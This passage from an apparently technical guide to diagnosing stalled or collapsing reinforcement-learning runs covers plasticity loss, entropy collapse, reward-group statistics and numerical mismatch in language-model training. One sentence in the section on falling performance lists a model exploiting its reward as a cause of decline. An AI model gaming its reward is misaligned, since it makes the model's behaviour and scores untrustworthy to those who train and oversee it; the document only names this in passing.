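Logging dormant units and feature rank takes little compute, and the best evidence for monitoring them comes from PPO. Moalla and colleagues trained PPO agents on six Atari games and four simulated robots, with five seeds per setting. They tested two activation functions on each robot, for a total of eight robot setups. The policy's feature rank fell in five of the six games and seven of the eight setups. Performance collapsed in three games and on three robots, and did so sooner when PPO made more passes over each batch.

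In the collapsed agents, most units in the last hidden layer were dead, so the policy gave almost the same action probabilities in every state. Those probabilities were nearly uniform, so their entropy was high. The problem would therefore show up in how much the action probabilities vary between states, but not in an entropy log.

A low rank also weakens PPO's clipping, which works only if an update for one state has little effect on others. Moalla and colleagues analyse a policy with a single remaining feature. For illustration, suppose this feature is 1 in state *x* and 3 in state *y*, the policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the first action has a positive advantage in both states. When this action's ratio reaches the limit of 1.2 in *y*, it is only 1.07 in *x*. The gradient from *x* keeps raising the action's probability in both states until the ratio in *x*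 also reaches 1.2, and by then the ratio in *y* is 1.54. In their experiments, the ratios went furthest outside the limits around the time of the collapse. While the rank was high, they found no clear relationship between the rank and how far the ratios exceeded the limits. On Atari, the danger seemed to begin at single-digit ranks.

A high rank doesn't guarantee that a network can learn. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) proves this with a counterexample. With 100 distinct inputs, the paper's network has a rank of 98 but can't reduce its error on a certain task at any learning rate, because the task depends entirely on the two missing directions. A sufficiently wide random network would very probably remove almost all of that error in one step.

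Even a direct plasticity score can be a poor guide to performance. In Bordne and Biedenkapp's experiments, agents with low plasticity mostly failed on tasks with four-legged robots, but on an easier task with a two-legged runner, agents with more plasticity did slightly worse than those with less.

Changing the suspected cause gives better evidence than logging it. Sokar and colleagues periodically gave dormant units new incoming weights and set their outgoing weights to zero, a method they call ReDo. This doesn't change the network's output if the unit was completely inactive. On 17 Atari games, ReDo beat resets and weight decay. Doing the same to random units or the most active ones caused performance to collapse, so the gain didn't come from new random weights alone.

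### When the value estimates diverge

A critic that learns from its own predictions can also become unstable. If it overestimates one action, the targets for the states leading to that action rise, which can raise the original estimate further. A simple check is to compare the largest estimate with the largest possible return. If no reward exceeds 1 and γ is 0.99, no true value can exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so an estimate of 1,000 must be wrong.

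Bordne and Biedenkapp added random noise to the observations or actions of SAC agents in three simulated control tasks, with five seeds per setting. At the highest level of observation noise, the value estimates for the four-legged robot diverged and training didn't recover. They concluded that in the hardest settings, unstable value estimates were the main cause of failure, ahead of gradual plasticity loss.

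The evidence for this comes mostly from the four-legged robot. With the same noise, agents controlling a walking humanoid also failed often, but without comparable overestimation. The two causes are also hard to separate, because learning very large targets can damage plasticity. Bordne and Biedenkapp cite earlier work that attributes the primacy bias to this kind of early divergence rather than to overfitting.

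If the critic's estimates exceed the highest possible return, stabilising the critic is the first thing to try. Language models trained with GRPO can't have this problem because they have no critic. The experiments in this section don't show whether such models lose plasticity, since all of them used much smaller networks for control, games or images.

### When PPO's policy becomes too narrow

For tasks with continuous actions, a PPO policy usually outputs an average action and adds random noise with a standard deviation σ. Training tends to reduce σ as the agent becomes more certain. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under mild assumptions, the gradient then grows at least in proportion to 1/σ, and the sharpest curvature of the objective at least in proportion to 1/σ². Halving σ also quadruples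 the KL divergence caused by a given shift *d* in the average action, which is *d*²/(2σ²) for a single action dimension. A learning rate that was safe at the start can therefore become too high as σ shrinks.

Grieco and colleagues then re-examined a standard test of plasticity loss, a simulated ant on a floor whose friction changes every two million steps. Dohare and colleagues had found that ordinary PPO got worse after the first change, and that L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, prevented the decline. Grieco and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 seeds and found that L2 also kept σ from collapsing. They then trained PPO without L2 but made σ follow the values recorded in the L2 run. These agents did about as well as those with L2, with rewards of around 4,000.

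In another experiment, they let σ shrink as usual and reduced the learning rate in proportion to σ². The collapse disappeared, but the reward stalled slightly above 2,000. Oversized steps therefore explain the collapse but not the whole loss of performance. With a small σ, the agent also tries too few different actions to discover a better way of walking.

Grieco and colleagues argue that σ alone explains why many remedies for plasticity loss work. This can't be true in general, because image classifiers and the Atari agents of Moalla and colleagues have no σ. For PPO with continuous actions, though, it suggests a simple test, in which σ is raised to its starting value and the rest of the network is left unchanged. Grieco and colleagues locked one joint of a simulated robot arm after training. Agents whose σ had been reset learned to work around the locked joint within 100 iterations, so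 their networks could still learn, while agents without the reset did much worse.

### Choosing a remedy

Resets work best for algorithms with a replay buffer, but each reset temporarily lowers performance, which could be dangerous for a real robot. Maheshwari and colleagues avoid this by using two networks. One acts while the other, newly reset, learns from the shared data, and they swap roles at fixed intervals. Across four control tasks and two update rates, the average return during training was about 38% higher than SAC's and 12% higher than with ordinary resets. When the researchers stopped resetting after 400,000 steps, performance declined, so the resets may have to continue for the whole run. The method also worked with PPO on the ant task, where it nearly doubled the return.

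L2 regularisation is simpler to add to PPO, but its strength needs tuning. On an ant task with constant friction, Dohare and colleagues found that ordinary PPO improved for about three million steps and then collapsed. By 20 million steps, the ant failed in every episode. L2 reduced the damage but made the weights so small that the agent couldn't commit to good behaviour.

Dohare and colleagues got better results by combining a little L2 with continual backpropagation, which reinitialises a tiny share of little-used units at every step. But when Grieco and colleagues tested the final policies on the changing-friction task without action noise, the combination scored about 20% lower than L2 alone. Comparisons between remedies should therefore include an evaluation without noise, because each remedy may leave the policy with a different σ.

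Moalla and colleagues propose penalizing changes in the inputs to the last hidden layer's units during an update. The penalty prevented collapse in two Atari games where some ordinary PPO runs had collapsed. Letting the policy and the critic share layers also helped in these games, but it ruined performance in a game with sparse rewards. Sharing layers also became harmful in one of the first two games when the researchers hid 90% of its rewards.

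The evidence on normalisation conflicts. Layer normalisation rescales the signals within a layer to a standard range. In Bordne and Biedenkapp's experiments, it mainly kept value estimates from diverging, and some plasticity loss still occurred. With noisy observations, resets alone did better than resets combined with layer normalisation at every noise level, but with noisy actions the combination did better. In Dohare and colleagues' supervised-learning tests, normalisation made plasticity loss worse. Layer normalisation is therefore a reasonable choice when the critic is unstable, but there is little reason to add it to resets that already work.

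Changing which data is sampled is another option for algorithms with a replay buffer. Wu and colleagues sample recent transitions more often, using a sampling weight that falls linearly with age to a minimum. On a simulated running humanoid, this improved SAC's performance by 17 to 30%, with the largest gain at five updates per transition. Favouring old data made performance worse. The best result came from combining recent data with shrink-and-perturb, which shrinks the network's weights and adds small random changes to them. Recent data is also closer to what the current policy encounters, so some of the gain may be unrelated to plasticity.

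### Telling plasticity loss from an oversized step

If a network resumes learning as soon as its regularisation is raised, as in the restart test by Beukman and colleagues, it had not lost its ability to learn. If it recovers only partly, it has probably lost some plasticity.

Failure to recover is weaker evidence about plasticity than recovery is. The network may have lost plasticity, but the run may also lack exploration or useful tasks. Comparing the network with a fresh one helps to separate these cases.

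| Restart with smaller policy changes | Trained network compared with a fresh one | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Full recovery | Learns about as well | The steps were too large |
| Recovery to a lower level than a new run with the same settings | Learns worse | Oversized steps and some plasticity loss |
| No recovery | Learns worse | Plasticity loss or a diverged critic: check the value estimates, then try a reset |
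| No recovery | Learns about as well | Another cause, such as poor exploration |

The two causes can also occur in sequence. More passes over each batch move the policy further and also brought on the PPO collapse sooner. Sokar and colleagues found that cutting DQN's learning rate to a quarter reduced the number of dormant units and improved scores, although ReDo at the original rate did better. Taking smaller steps from the start may therefore prevent damage that switching to them later can't repair.

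It is worth repeating the restart from a checkpoint saved before the score or feature rank began to fall. If only the earlier checkpoint recovers, training should continue from it with smaller steps, because the later checkpoint would need a reset first.

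## Testing whether exploration or useful tasks have run out

A run can stall even if its update steps are small enough and its network can still learn. The algorithm learns by comparing the rewards of different actions, so the policy must try different actions and the tasks must reward those actions differently. If either condition fails, further rollouts use compute but provide almost nothing to learn from.

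Exploration and useful tasks often run out together, but the remedies differ. If a language model words its solutions in many ways and still gets all of them right, it needs harder tasks. If it has settled on one approach to each problem but still makes mistakes often enough for its rewards to vary, its tasks are useful but it has stopped exploring.

### When every answer earns the same reward

When all eight answers in a group are right (reward 1) or all are wrong (reward 0), every reward equals the group's mean. GRPO's formula would then divide zero by zero, and standard implementations set the advantages to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes.

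For a prompt that the model solves with probability *p*, *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) gives the probability that a group of *G* answers is unanimous:

$$P(\text{unanimous}) = p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

| Success rate on the prompt | 8 answers | 16 answers | 512 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% | about 0% |
| 10% or 90% | 43% | 19% | about 0% |
| 1% or 99% | 92% | 85% | 0.6% |
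| 0% or 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Sampling more answers per prompt can therefore recover a training signal from very easy and very hard prompts, but not from prompts the model always or never solves.

Among mixed groups, the balance between right and wrong answers matters less. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves an upper bound on the gradient that is proportional to the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the bound is highest when half the answers are right. In a group of eight, the absolute values of the advantages add up to 8 with four correct answers and still to 5.3 with one.

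Even when a group's answers are all right or all wrong, training on them can still change the model if the objective includes a penalty on the KL divergence from the starting model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) collected 190 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got either right every time or wrong every time in 512 attempts. In training on these problems, the penalty dominated the updates, which mainly kept the model close to its starting point.

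### When the policy stops exploring

In entropy collapse, the policy's entropy falls steeply during training until the model is nearly certain of each next token. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, tracked it in 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. The last two thirds of training brought less than 7% of the gain.

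Validation performance *R* and entropy *H* fitted a simple curve in these runs:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b.$$

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the model and the training data. Suppose a run scores 30% when its entropy is 0.6 and 38% when its entropy has fallen to 0.2. Fitting the curve to these two points gives *a* = 13.3 and *b* = 54.3. The curve reaches its ceiling of *b* − *a*, or 41%, at zero entropy, so after gaining 8 points the run can gain only 3 more, however long it continues.

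The curve, fitted to the first 36 training steps, predicted performance over the next 200 with a typical error of 0.9 points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. Even predictions this accurate don't prove that low entropy causes the plateau. Entropy fell steadily while performance rose steadily, and a curve relating two steady trends will often fit well. Cui and colleagues also warn that other models and training data have shown different patterns.

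Training discarded every group of responses that all received the same reward. Every prompt the runs trained on therefore had mixed rewards, so groups with identical rewards can't explain why these runs levelled off.

Entropy falls because the model is usually right when it is confident. If a policy chooses between two actions 80/20 and the likelier one is better, an update might move it to 90/10, which lowers its entropy from 0.50 to 0.33. If the rarer action is better, an update to 70/30 raises the entropy to 0.61. For one policy-gradient step with learning rate η, Cui and colleagues derive the approximation

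$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\operatorname{Cov}\big(\log \pi(a),\ \pi(a)\,A(a)\big),$$

where π(*a*) is an action's probability and *A*(*a*) its advantage. The covariance is positive when probable actions also tend to have high advantages, and it stayed positive throughout their test run. The derivation assumes that the algorithm can adjust each action's probability in each state independently, which isn't true of a neural network, but the measured changes in entropy followed the covariance closely.

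### What to log

The share of mixed groups shows how much of the generated data can contribute to learning. Software that discards unanimous groups has to record this share first, because afterwards it is always 100%. All-correct and all-wrong groups need separate counts, as explained in the discussion of stalled and saturated runs.

Entropy is best measured on a fixed set of prompts with fixed sampling settings, because changing the training tasks can change entropy even if the model stays the same. Pass@k on held-out problems helps check whether lower entropy has stopped the model from finding some solutions. Comparing the model's confidence with its accuracy may also help, because *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that deeper entropy collapse was associated with worse calibration.

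| Entropy | Groups | Likely reading | First thing to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near zero | Mostly mixed | Exploration has narrowed | Control the entropy from an earlier checkpoint |
| Steady | Mostly all correct | The tasks are too easy | Harder or new tasks |
| Steady | Mostly all wrong | The tasks are too hard | Easier tasks, partial credit or more answers per prompt |
| Near zero | Mostly all wrong | The model is confidently wrong | An earlier checkpoint or worked solutions from a stronger model |
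| Steady | Mostly mixed | Probably another cause | The restart with smaller policy changes |

There is no universal threshold for "near zero", so the trend within a run is more informative than the value. For robots with continuous actions, the corresponding quantity is the standard deviation of the action noise.

### Keeping the policy from narrowing

An entropy bonus, the usual remedy in PPO, did not work well for language models in Cui and colleagues' tests. Weights of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, while 0.01 made entropy explode. A weight of 0.005 kept entropy stable but did not beat the other baselines. A KL penalty towards the starting model also stabilised entropy but lowered performance.

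A tiny fraction of tokens causes most of the collapse. At the first training step of a 7-billion-parameter model, the top 0.02% of tokens had an average covariance of 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. Cui and colleagues therefore intervened only on such tokens. Clip-Cov removes a random few of them from the gradient, and KL-Cov penalises changes to the ones with the highest covariance. They compared both methods with GRPO and with "clip-higher", a technique from DAPO. Clip-higher raises the upper clipping limit, here from 1.2 to 1.28, so that unlikely tokens can gain probability faster.

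| Average score on seven mathematics tests | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| Clip-higher | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

These scores don't include the variation between seeds, so the differences of about 2 points for the smaller model are weaker evidence than the differences for the larger one. Clip-higher helped early on, but training with it later became unstable and performance declined.

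The ceiling from the fitted curve applies only to runs that don't control entropy. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* that entropy change isn't directly tied to performance and can follow a schedule, like a learning rate. Their method, Entrocraft, drops answers with positive advantages when entropy is below the target and those with negative advantages when it is too high. The best schedule started with high entropy and lowered it slowly and linearly, which kept models improving for up to four times as long before levelling off.

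### Finding prompts with mixed rewards

DAPO, which trains only on mixed groups, generates answers to extra prompts until it has enough such groups to fill the batch. The discarded answers take as much compute to generate as the ones it keeps. If only a fifth of the groups are mixed, DAPO must generate five groups, on average, for each one it can use. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) avoids some of this computation by estimating each prompt's difficulty first and generating answers only for prompts with an intermediate predicted success rate. GRESO, which *Selective Rollout* (2026) describes, uses each prompt's rewards from earlier epochs to predict which groups will be unanimous.

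Another approach keeps the unanimous groups and gives them an artificial signal. According to *EP-GRPO* (2026), RL-ZVP builds non-zero advantages from each token's entropy. Yang and colleagues' result with imaginary rewards is a reason for caution, since their model ended up worse than before training.

It is hard to tell which selection method is best. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* found no earlier comparison that varied the number of prompts against the number of answers per prompt, or tuned the learning rate for each combination. Selection can only move compute towards prompts that still have mixed rewards, so when few are left, the run needs more answers per prompt or new tasks. Two experiments tried these options on the same stalled model.

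### BroRL: more answers per prompt

The model has 1.5 billion parameters and comes from ProRL, a 2025 project that tested how much very long training can improve a language model. After 3,000 training steps on mathematics, programming, science, instruction-following and logic puzzles, the model had almost stopped improving. *BroRL* continued training from this checkpoint on 64 GPUs, once with 16 answers per prompt, as in ProRL, and once with 512.

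| | Added steps | Hours | Maths | Code | Reasoning puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | – | – | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 answers | 225 | 56.3 | 62.08 | 52.26 | 62.10 |
| 16 answers | 535 | 133.8 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 answers | 107 | 98.1 | 62.62 | 53.31 | 62.71 |
| 512 answers | 191 | 173.8 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

With 16 answers, the 77.5 hours of training after the first evaluation raised the code score by half a point, did not raise the maths score, and erased most of the earlier gain on reasoning puzzles. With 512 answers, the model was ahead on all three after 98.1 hours and was still improving when the run ended.

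The gains are small, however. In a separate comparison at about 140 hours, covering more than 10,000 problem results, the average difference in pass@1 was 0.0033, or a third of a percentage point. The difference is statistically significant (*t* = 4.84), but the test treats the problems as the sample, so it can't show how much the result would change with another training seed.

Some of the advantage comes from efficiency. With 512 answers per prompt, 62% of the generated answers were in mixed groups, compared with 41% with 16 answers per prompt. Generation was also nearly twice as fast, because the hardware could share more work between answers to the same prompt. The 512-answer run had generated about 8% more answers by step 107 than the 16-answer run had by step 535, but it had trained on about 60% more.

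### What the BroRL comparison isolates

*BroRL* attributes the improvement to broader exploration and supports this with a mass-balance argument, which tracks how one update moves probability between correct and incorrect tokens. The change in the total probability of correct tokens has three parts. The first two, raising the probability of sampled correct tokens and lowering that of sampled incorrect ones, can only increase the total. The third comes from shifts in the probabilities of unsampled tokens, which can take probability away from correct tokens that couldn't earn a reward because they weren't sampled.

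A token with probability *p* contributes to this third part, on average, in proportion to

$$p^2(1-p)^N,$$

where *N* is the number of samples. For a correct token with a probability of 1%, the factor (1 − *p*)^*N* is 0.85 with 16 samples and 0.006 with 512. With enough samples the harmful part almost disappears, so the total probability of correct tokens should rise.

The argument assumes a single update to the probabilities of single tokens. A real answer contains thousands of tokens, and any particular wording is so improbable that 512 samples will miss nearly all the correct wordings. The argument could still hold for general approaches to a problem, which are far fewer than wordings, but the proof doesn't cover them. It also doesn't cover the effect of sampling across a hundred updates. *BroRL*'s simulation ran for 1,000 updates and found the same benefit from more samples, but it also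 used single tokens.

Lower update noise could also explain the gain, without any change in exploration, because the number of answers per prompt wasn't the only thing that changed. BroRL used 128 prompts per update where ProRL used 512, but the total number of answers per update still rose eightfold, from 8,192 to 65,536. The learning rate rose by the square root of that increase, or about 2.8 times. In the simple problem with the known optimum, eight times the data and a step 2.8 times as large bring a run about 1.7 times closer to the optimum.

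How much the noise fell is uncertain, though. With *P* prompts and *G* answers to each, the variance of the gradient estimate is roughly

$$\frac{V_{\text{prompts}}}{P} + \frac{V_{\text{answers}}}{P\,G},$$

where the first term comes from the choice of prompts and the second from the randomness of the answers. BroRL's settings make the second term eight times smaller but the first four times larger. The total falls only if differences between answers to the same prompt were the main source of noise.

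A run with 16 answers to each of 4,096 prompts would help settle this, because it would have the same number of answers per update as BroRL and could use the same learning rate. If it did as well as BroRL, broad exploration of each prompt would be unnecessary. *BroRL* includes no such run. It also tested nothing between 16 and 512 answers per prompt, so its results don't show how many answers are enough.

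### RLVE: new tasks that get harder

Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026), in *RLVE*, trained the same checkpoint on different tasks. They wrote 400 programs, each of which generates unlimited problems of one kind and checks the answers. One program, for example, generates lists of numbers for the model to sort. Each program starts at its easiest level and adds a harder one, such as longer lists, whenever the model gets at least 90% of the answers right at the hardest level so far. The program eventually drops the easiest levels.

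Training on new tasks raised the model's average on six tests of mathematics, programming and logic by 3.37 points in about 1,100 GPU-hours. Continuing on the old tasks raised it by 0.49 points in 3,600 GPU-hours. The gain per GPU-hour was about 22 times as large on the new tasks (3.06 points per 1,000 GPU-hours, compared with 0.14). This ratio probably exaggerates the difference, because gains usually shrink as a run goes on and the old-task run was more than three times as long. But the new-task run also gained about seven times as much in total, with less compute.

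The comparison run came from the ProRL team and was probably the 225-step continuation in *BroRL*, since 56.3 hours on 64 GPUs is 3,603 GPU-hours. The two runs may therefore differ in more than their tasks. *RLVE*'s points also aren't comparable with *BroRL*'s, because the papers used different sets of tests.

Other experiments in *RLVE* separate the effects better. Zeng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on sorting alone and on multiplication alone. With a fixed range of easy problems, the share of mixed groups eventually dropped to zero and learning stopped. With a fixed range that extended to very hard problems, the share stayed above zero but well below its level with adaptive difficulty, and the model learned more slowly. They also trained four models, including the stalled one, on 256 kinds of problem at once, and adaptive difficulty beat a fixed range for all four.

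Increasing the number of kinds of training problem from 1 to 4, 16 and 256 also steadily improved results on 50 kinds that the models had never seen. A single program can generate unlimited problems, so this improvement can't come from more data of the same kind. A run that has exhausted its tasks may therefore need new kinds of problem as well as harder versions of the old ones.

*BroRL* and *RLVE* make a strong case that the ProRL plateau was premature. Each started from the same weights, changed the training setup in a different way, and improved the model more than continued training under the old setup did.

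### More gradient without a higher plateau

Restoring the learning signal doesn't always help. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to decide at each point in a group conversation whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking is right in only about 13% of cases. The model's macro-F1, which weighs performance on the two choices equally, was 0.536 before training and 0.520 or 0.549 afterwards, depending on the reward. These differences were within the variation between seeds.

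Mendi and Bent tested whether the plateau came from unanimous groups, which made up about 15 of every 16. They doubled the group size from 8 to 16, trained for 250 iterations instead of 150, and raised the sampling temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more frequent, from 0.8 to 1.0. The unanimous share fell to about 3 in 16. They estimate that this run had five to ten times as much usable gradient, but its held-out score levelled off in the same range.

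One likely reason is that the model was confidently wrong on the cases it most needed to learn, and groups in which all 16 answers make the same mistake still contribute nothing. The new mixed groups may also have contained little useful information. With only two possible answers, extra randomness will sometimes turn a wrong answer into the right one without better reasoning, and GRPO then rewards all the reasoning that preceded the lucky answer.

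With only 60 items, the test was too small to rule out a modest improvement, since a plain success rate near 50% would have a 95% interval of about ±13 points. *Why2Speak* is still a useful counterexample, because a tenfold rise in usable gradient should have had a visible effect if it had fixed the real problem. A higher share of mixed groups shows that a remedy has changed the training signal, but the held-out score is needed to tell whether the change helps.

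### Whether the starting model sets the ceiling

Some researchers think such plateaus occur because reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already produce. On this view, the starting model limits what any amount of training can achieve.

The best-known evidence comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models before and after training by pass@k. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 percentage points more problems within 128 attempts before training than after. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because the result also held for programming problems, where guessing a program that passes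 every unit test is nearly impossible.

Training with 32 answers per prompt instead of 8 improved pass@k slightly but did not close the gap. Raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the starting model's also helped a little but left a gap, so lost entropy explains only part of the narrowing. But adding randomness after training may not have the same effect as keeping it during training. Learning from a stronger model's worked solutions raised pass@k above the starting model's at every *k*.

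According to *BroRL*, *ProRL* showed the opposite, that prolonged training can expand the range of problems a model can solve. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model trained for much longer could eventually overtake the starting model.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found both outcomes in the same models. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on 48,000 mathematics problems, then sampled up to 1,024 answers per test question. The table shows how many questions each model solved at least once. Results for BoxNet, a set of planning puzzles, are percentages.

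| Test | Model and training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoxNet | Qwen, maths | 34% | 51% |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | Qwen, maths | 23 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| AIME 2025 | Gemma, maths | 20 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen, maths | 27 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| CodeContests (programming) | Qwen, maths | 238 of 377 | 240 of 377 |
| CodeContests | Qwen, maths and code | 238 of 377 | 228 of 377 |

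The AIME changes are too small to support any conclusion. For Qwen, they involve only four questions, three of which had between one and three correct answers out of 1,024 before or after training. Cheng and colleagues calculate that a split like this would arise by chance half the time. On CodeContests, 22 questions went from solved to unsolved after training on maths and code, and 12 went from unsolved to solved. This difference could also be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.12).

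Some individual changes are much too large for that. The starting model solved one of the lost programming problems in 375 of 1,024 attempts, and the trained model never solved it because all its programs were too slow. On another problem, the number of successful attempts rose from 0 to 74.

Cheng and colleagues explain both directions by a change in how often the model picks each strategy. They had another language model classify the strategies in 16 answers per question from Qwen before and after maths training. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that was absent from the starting model's 16 answers to the same question. Those strategies may not be new, because a strategy that the starting model uses 2% of the time would be missing from 16 answers in 72% of cases. Pass@1024 can rise when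 training makes a rare strategy common and fall when it makes a useful one rarer, so neither result shows whether training creates abilities that the model never had.

For someone with a stalled run, this dispute matters less than it may seem. Yue and colleagues found a gap of more than 40 percentage points between the trained model's pass@1 and the starting model's pass@256 for every algorithm they tried. Even if the starting model's pass@256 were a hard limit, it would be far too high to explain why pass@1 had stopped rising.

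The starting model is more useful for diagnosis. Sampling it and the stalled model many times on the held-out problems that the stalled model fails will show which of them the starting model could solve. If it regularly solved many of them, training has suppressed methods that worked, and the remedy is to return to an earlier checkpoint and control the entropy. If neither model solves a problem in 1,024 attempts, the true success rate is probably below 0.3%. Even groups of 512 answers would then often contain no correct one, so easier versions of the task, partial credit or a stronger model's solutions are better than more sampling.

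## Finding out why performance falls

When a run gets worse, a saved checkpoint may still hold the earlier, better policy. The declines described so far came from updates that were too large for their data, as in Kinetix, or from features that had lost their variety, as in some PPO agents. Language-model runs can also decline because the generation and training software compute different probabilities for the same answers, because an outdated policy generated the answers, because the answers grow past the length limit, or because the model exploits the reward.

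### When two programs disagree about the same model

Most language-model runs use one program to generate answers quickly and another to compute gradients. Both load the same weights, but they do the arithmetic and rounding differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The training program then learns from answers that its own version of the policy didn't produce.

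The usual correction, importance sampling, multiplies each contribution to the gradient by an importance ratio, the token's probability according to the training program divided by its probability according to the generator. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, split this ratio into two factors:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t)} \times \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}$$

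Here $\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t)$ is the generator's probability for token $y_t$, given the text before it. $\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)$ is the training program's probability with the same weights, and $\pi_\theta(y_t)$ is its probability with the current weights. The factor $\pi_{\text{old}}/\mu_{\text{old}}$ measures the numerical mismatch, and $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$ measures how much the policy has changed since it generated the answer. The ratio in standard PPO or GRPO is only the second factor, so clipping it doesn't correct the mismatch.

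Small differences compound because the ratio for a whole answer is the product of its token ratios. Suppose every token has a ratio of 1.001.

| Tokens in the answer | Product of the ratios | 1 plus the sum of the deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.105 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.72 | 2 |
| 12,000 | about 160,000 | 13 |

Most algorithms weight tokens one at a time. Zheng and colleagues show that this amounts to replacing the product with the sum in the last column, an approximation that is accurate for short answers or tiny differences but not for a long chain of reasoning.

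Real deviations go in both directions, but they don't cancel out. Suppose the generator chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, while the training program computes 0.55 and 0.45 (a larger gap than usual). The logarithm of the ratio of the training program's probability to the generator's is −0.087 for the first token and +0.118 for the second. Its average, weighted by how often the generator picks each token, is −0.0051. Over 1,000 such choices the logarithms add up to −5.1 on average, so a typical answer has a ratio of about 0.006. The mean ratio over all possible answers is still exactly 1, because a few rare answers have enormous ratios. Weighting whole answers by this ratio therefore gives the right gradient on average, but with a lot of noise.

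*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) explains how, without a correction, disagreement between the two programs biases the gradient. When every possible next token at some point in an answer has the same advantage, there is nothing to learn about which to choose, and the average gradient there is zero if the programs agree. If they disagree, a term of $-\bar a\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$ remains, where $\bar a$ is the average advantage at that point. This term pulls the trained policy $\pi_\theta$ towards the generator's probabilities $\mu$ when the answer is going well and pushes it away from them after a mistake.

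### Repairing the mismatch

Zheng and colleagues tested the correction on a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, which sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks, or experts. They generated answers with 8-bit numbers and trained with 16-bit numbers, which makes the mismatch unusually large. With one gradient step per batch, training without the correction soon collapsed and entropy dropped sharply. With truncated importance weights, which cap each ratio at a limit (here 5), the same algorithm was the most stable of those tested and scored highest on 90 competition problems.

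Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, reduced the mismatch itself by using FP16 instead of BF16, the number format most runs use. Both formats take 16 bits, but the next number after 1 is about 1.001 in FP16 and about 1.008 in BF16. FP16 gets this extra precision by covering a much narrower range of magnitudes.

For a clean test, Qi and colleagues selected 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved in 20 to 80% of its attempts. The model already solved each problem some of the time, so a sound algorithm should approach 100% accuracy on this training set. Where the table gives two figures, each comes from a different training framework.

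| Method | Format | Best training accuracy | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | BF16 | 73% and 84% | Performance then fell |
| GRPO with truncated token weights | BF16 | 82% and 88% | Lasted longer, then collapsed |
| GRPO with whole-answer weights, dropping answers with ratios above 3 | BF16 | 95% | Stable but slow |
| Basic policy gradient with importance weights | FP16 | 99% | Stable |

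Before training, the model did about equally well on competition problems in FP16 and BF16, so FP16's advantage came from better training rather than better generation. In another experiment that supports the same cause, Qi and colleagues kept BF16 for training and raised only the generator's precision to 32 bits. The run became fully stable, but generation took almost three times as long. FP16 was just as fast as BF16 and made the whole-answer mismatch about 24 times smaller.

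FP16 also helped other models. A 3-billion-parameter model became unstable after about 150 steps in BF16 but kept improving in FP16. FP16's narrow range can turn very small gradients into zero, which standard frameworks prevent by scaling the loss up and then scaling the gradients back down. Qi and colleagues warn that extremely large models may still run into overflow. A narrower fix is to raise precision only in the last layer. This increased the fitted asymptote for Khatri and colleagues, but Qi and colleagues cite reports that it did not prevent collapse.

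Truncated token weights kept Zheng and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter model stable but only delayed the collapse of Qi and colleagues' smaller model. The number of gradient steps is probably one reason for the difference, since Qi and colleagues took four per batch. When Zheng and colleagues took two or four, training collapsed early despite the weights unless they added both clipping and a technique called Routing Replay.

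In mixture-of-experts models, a tiny numerical difference can send a token to different experts and change its probability a lot. Routing Replay addresses this by recording which experts processed each token and using the same ones during training. Zheng and colleagues found that replaying the training program's own earlier choices worked better with two steps per batch, while replaying the generator's choices worked better with four or eight.

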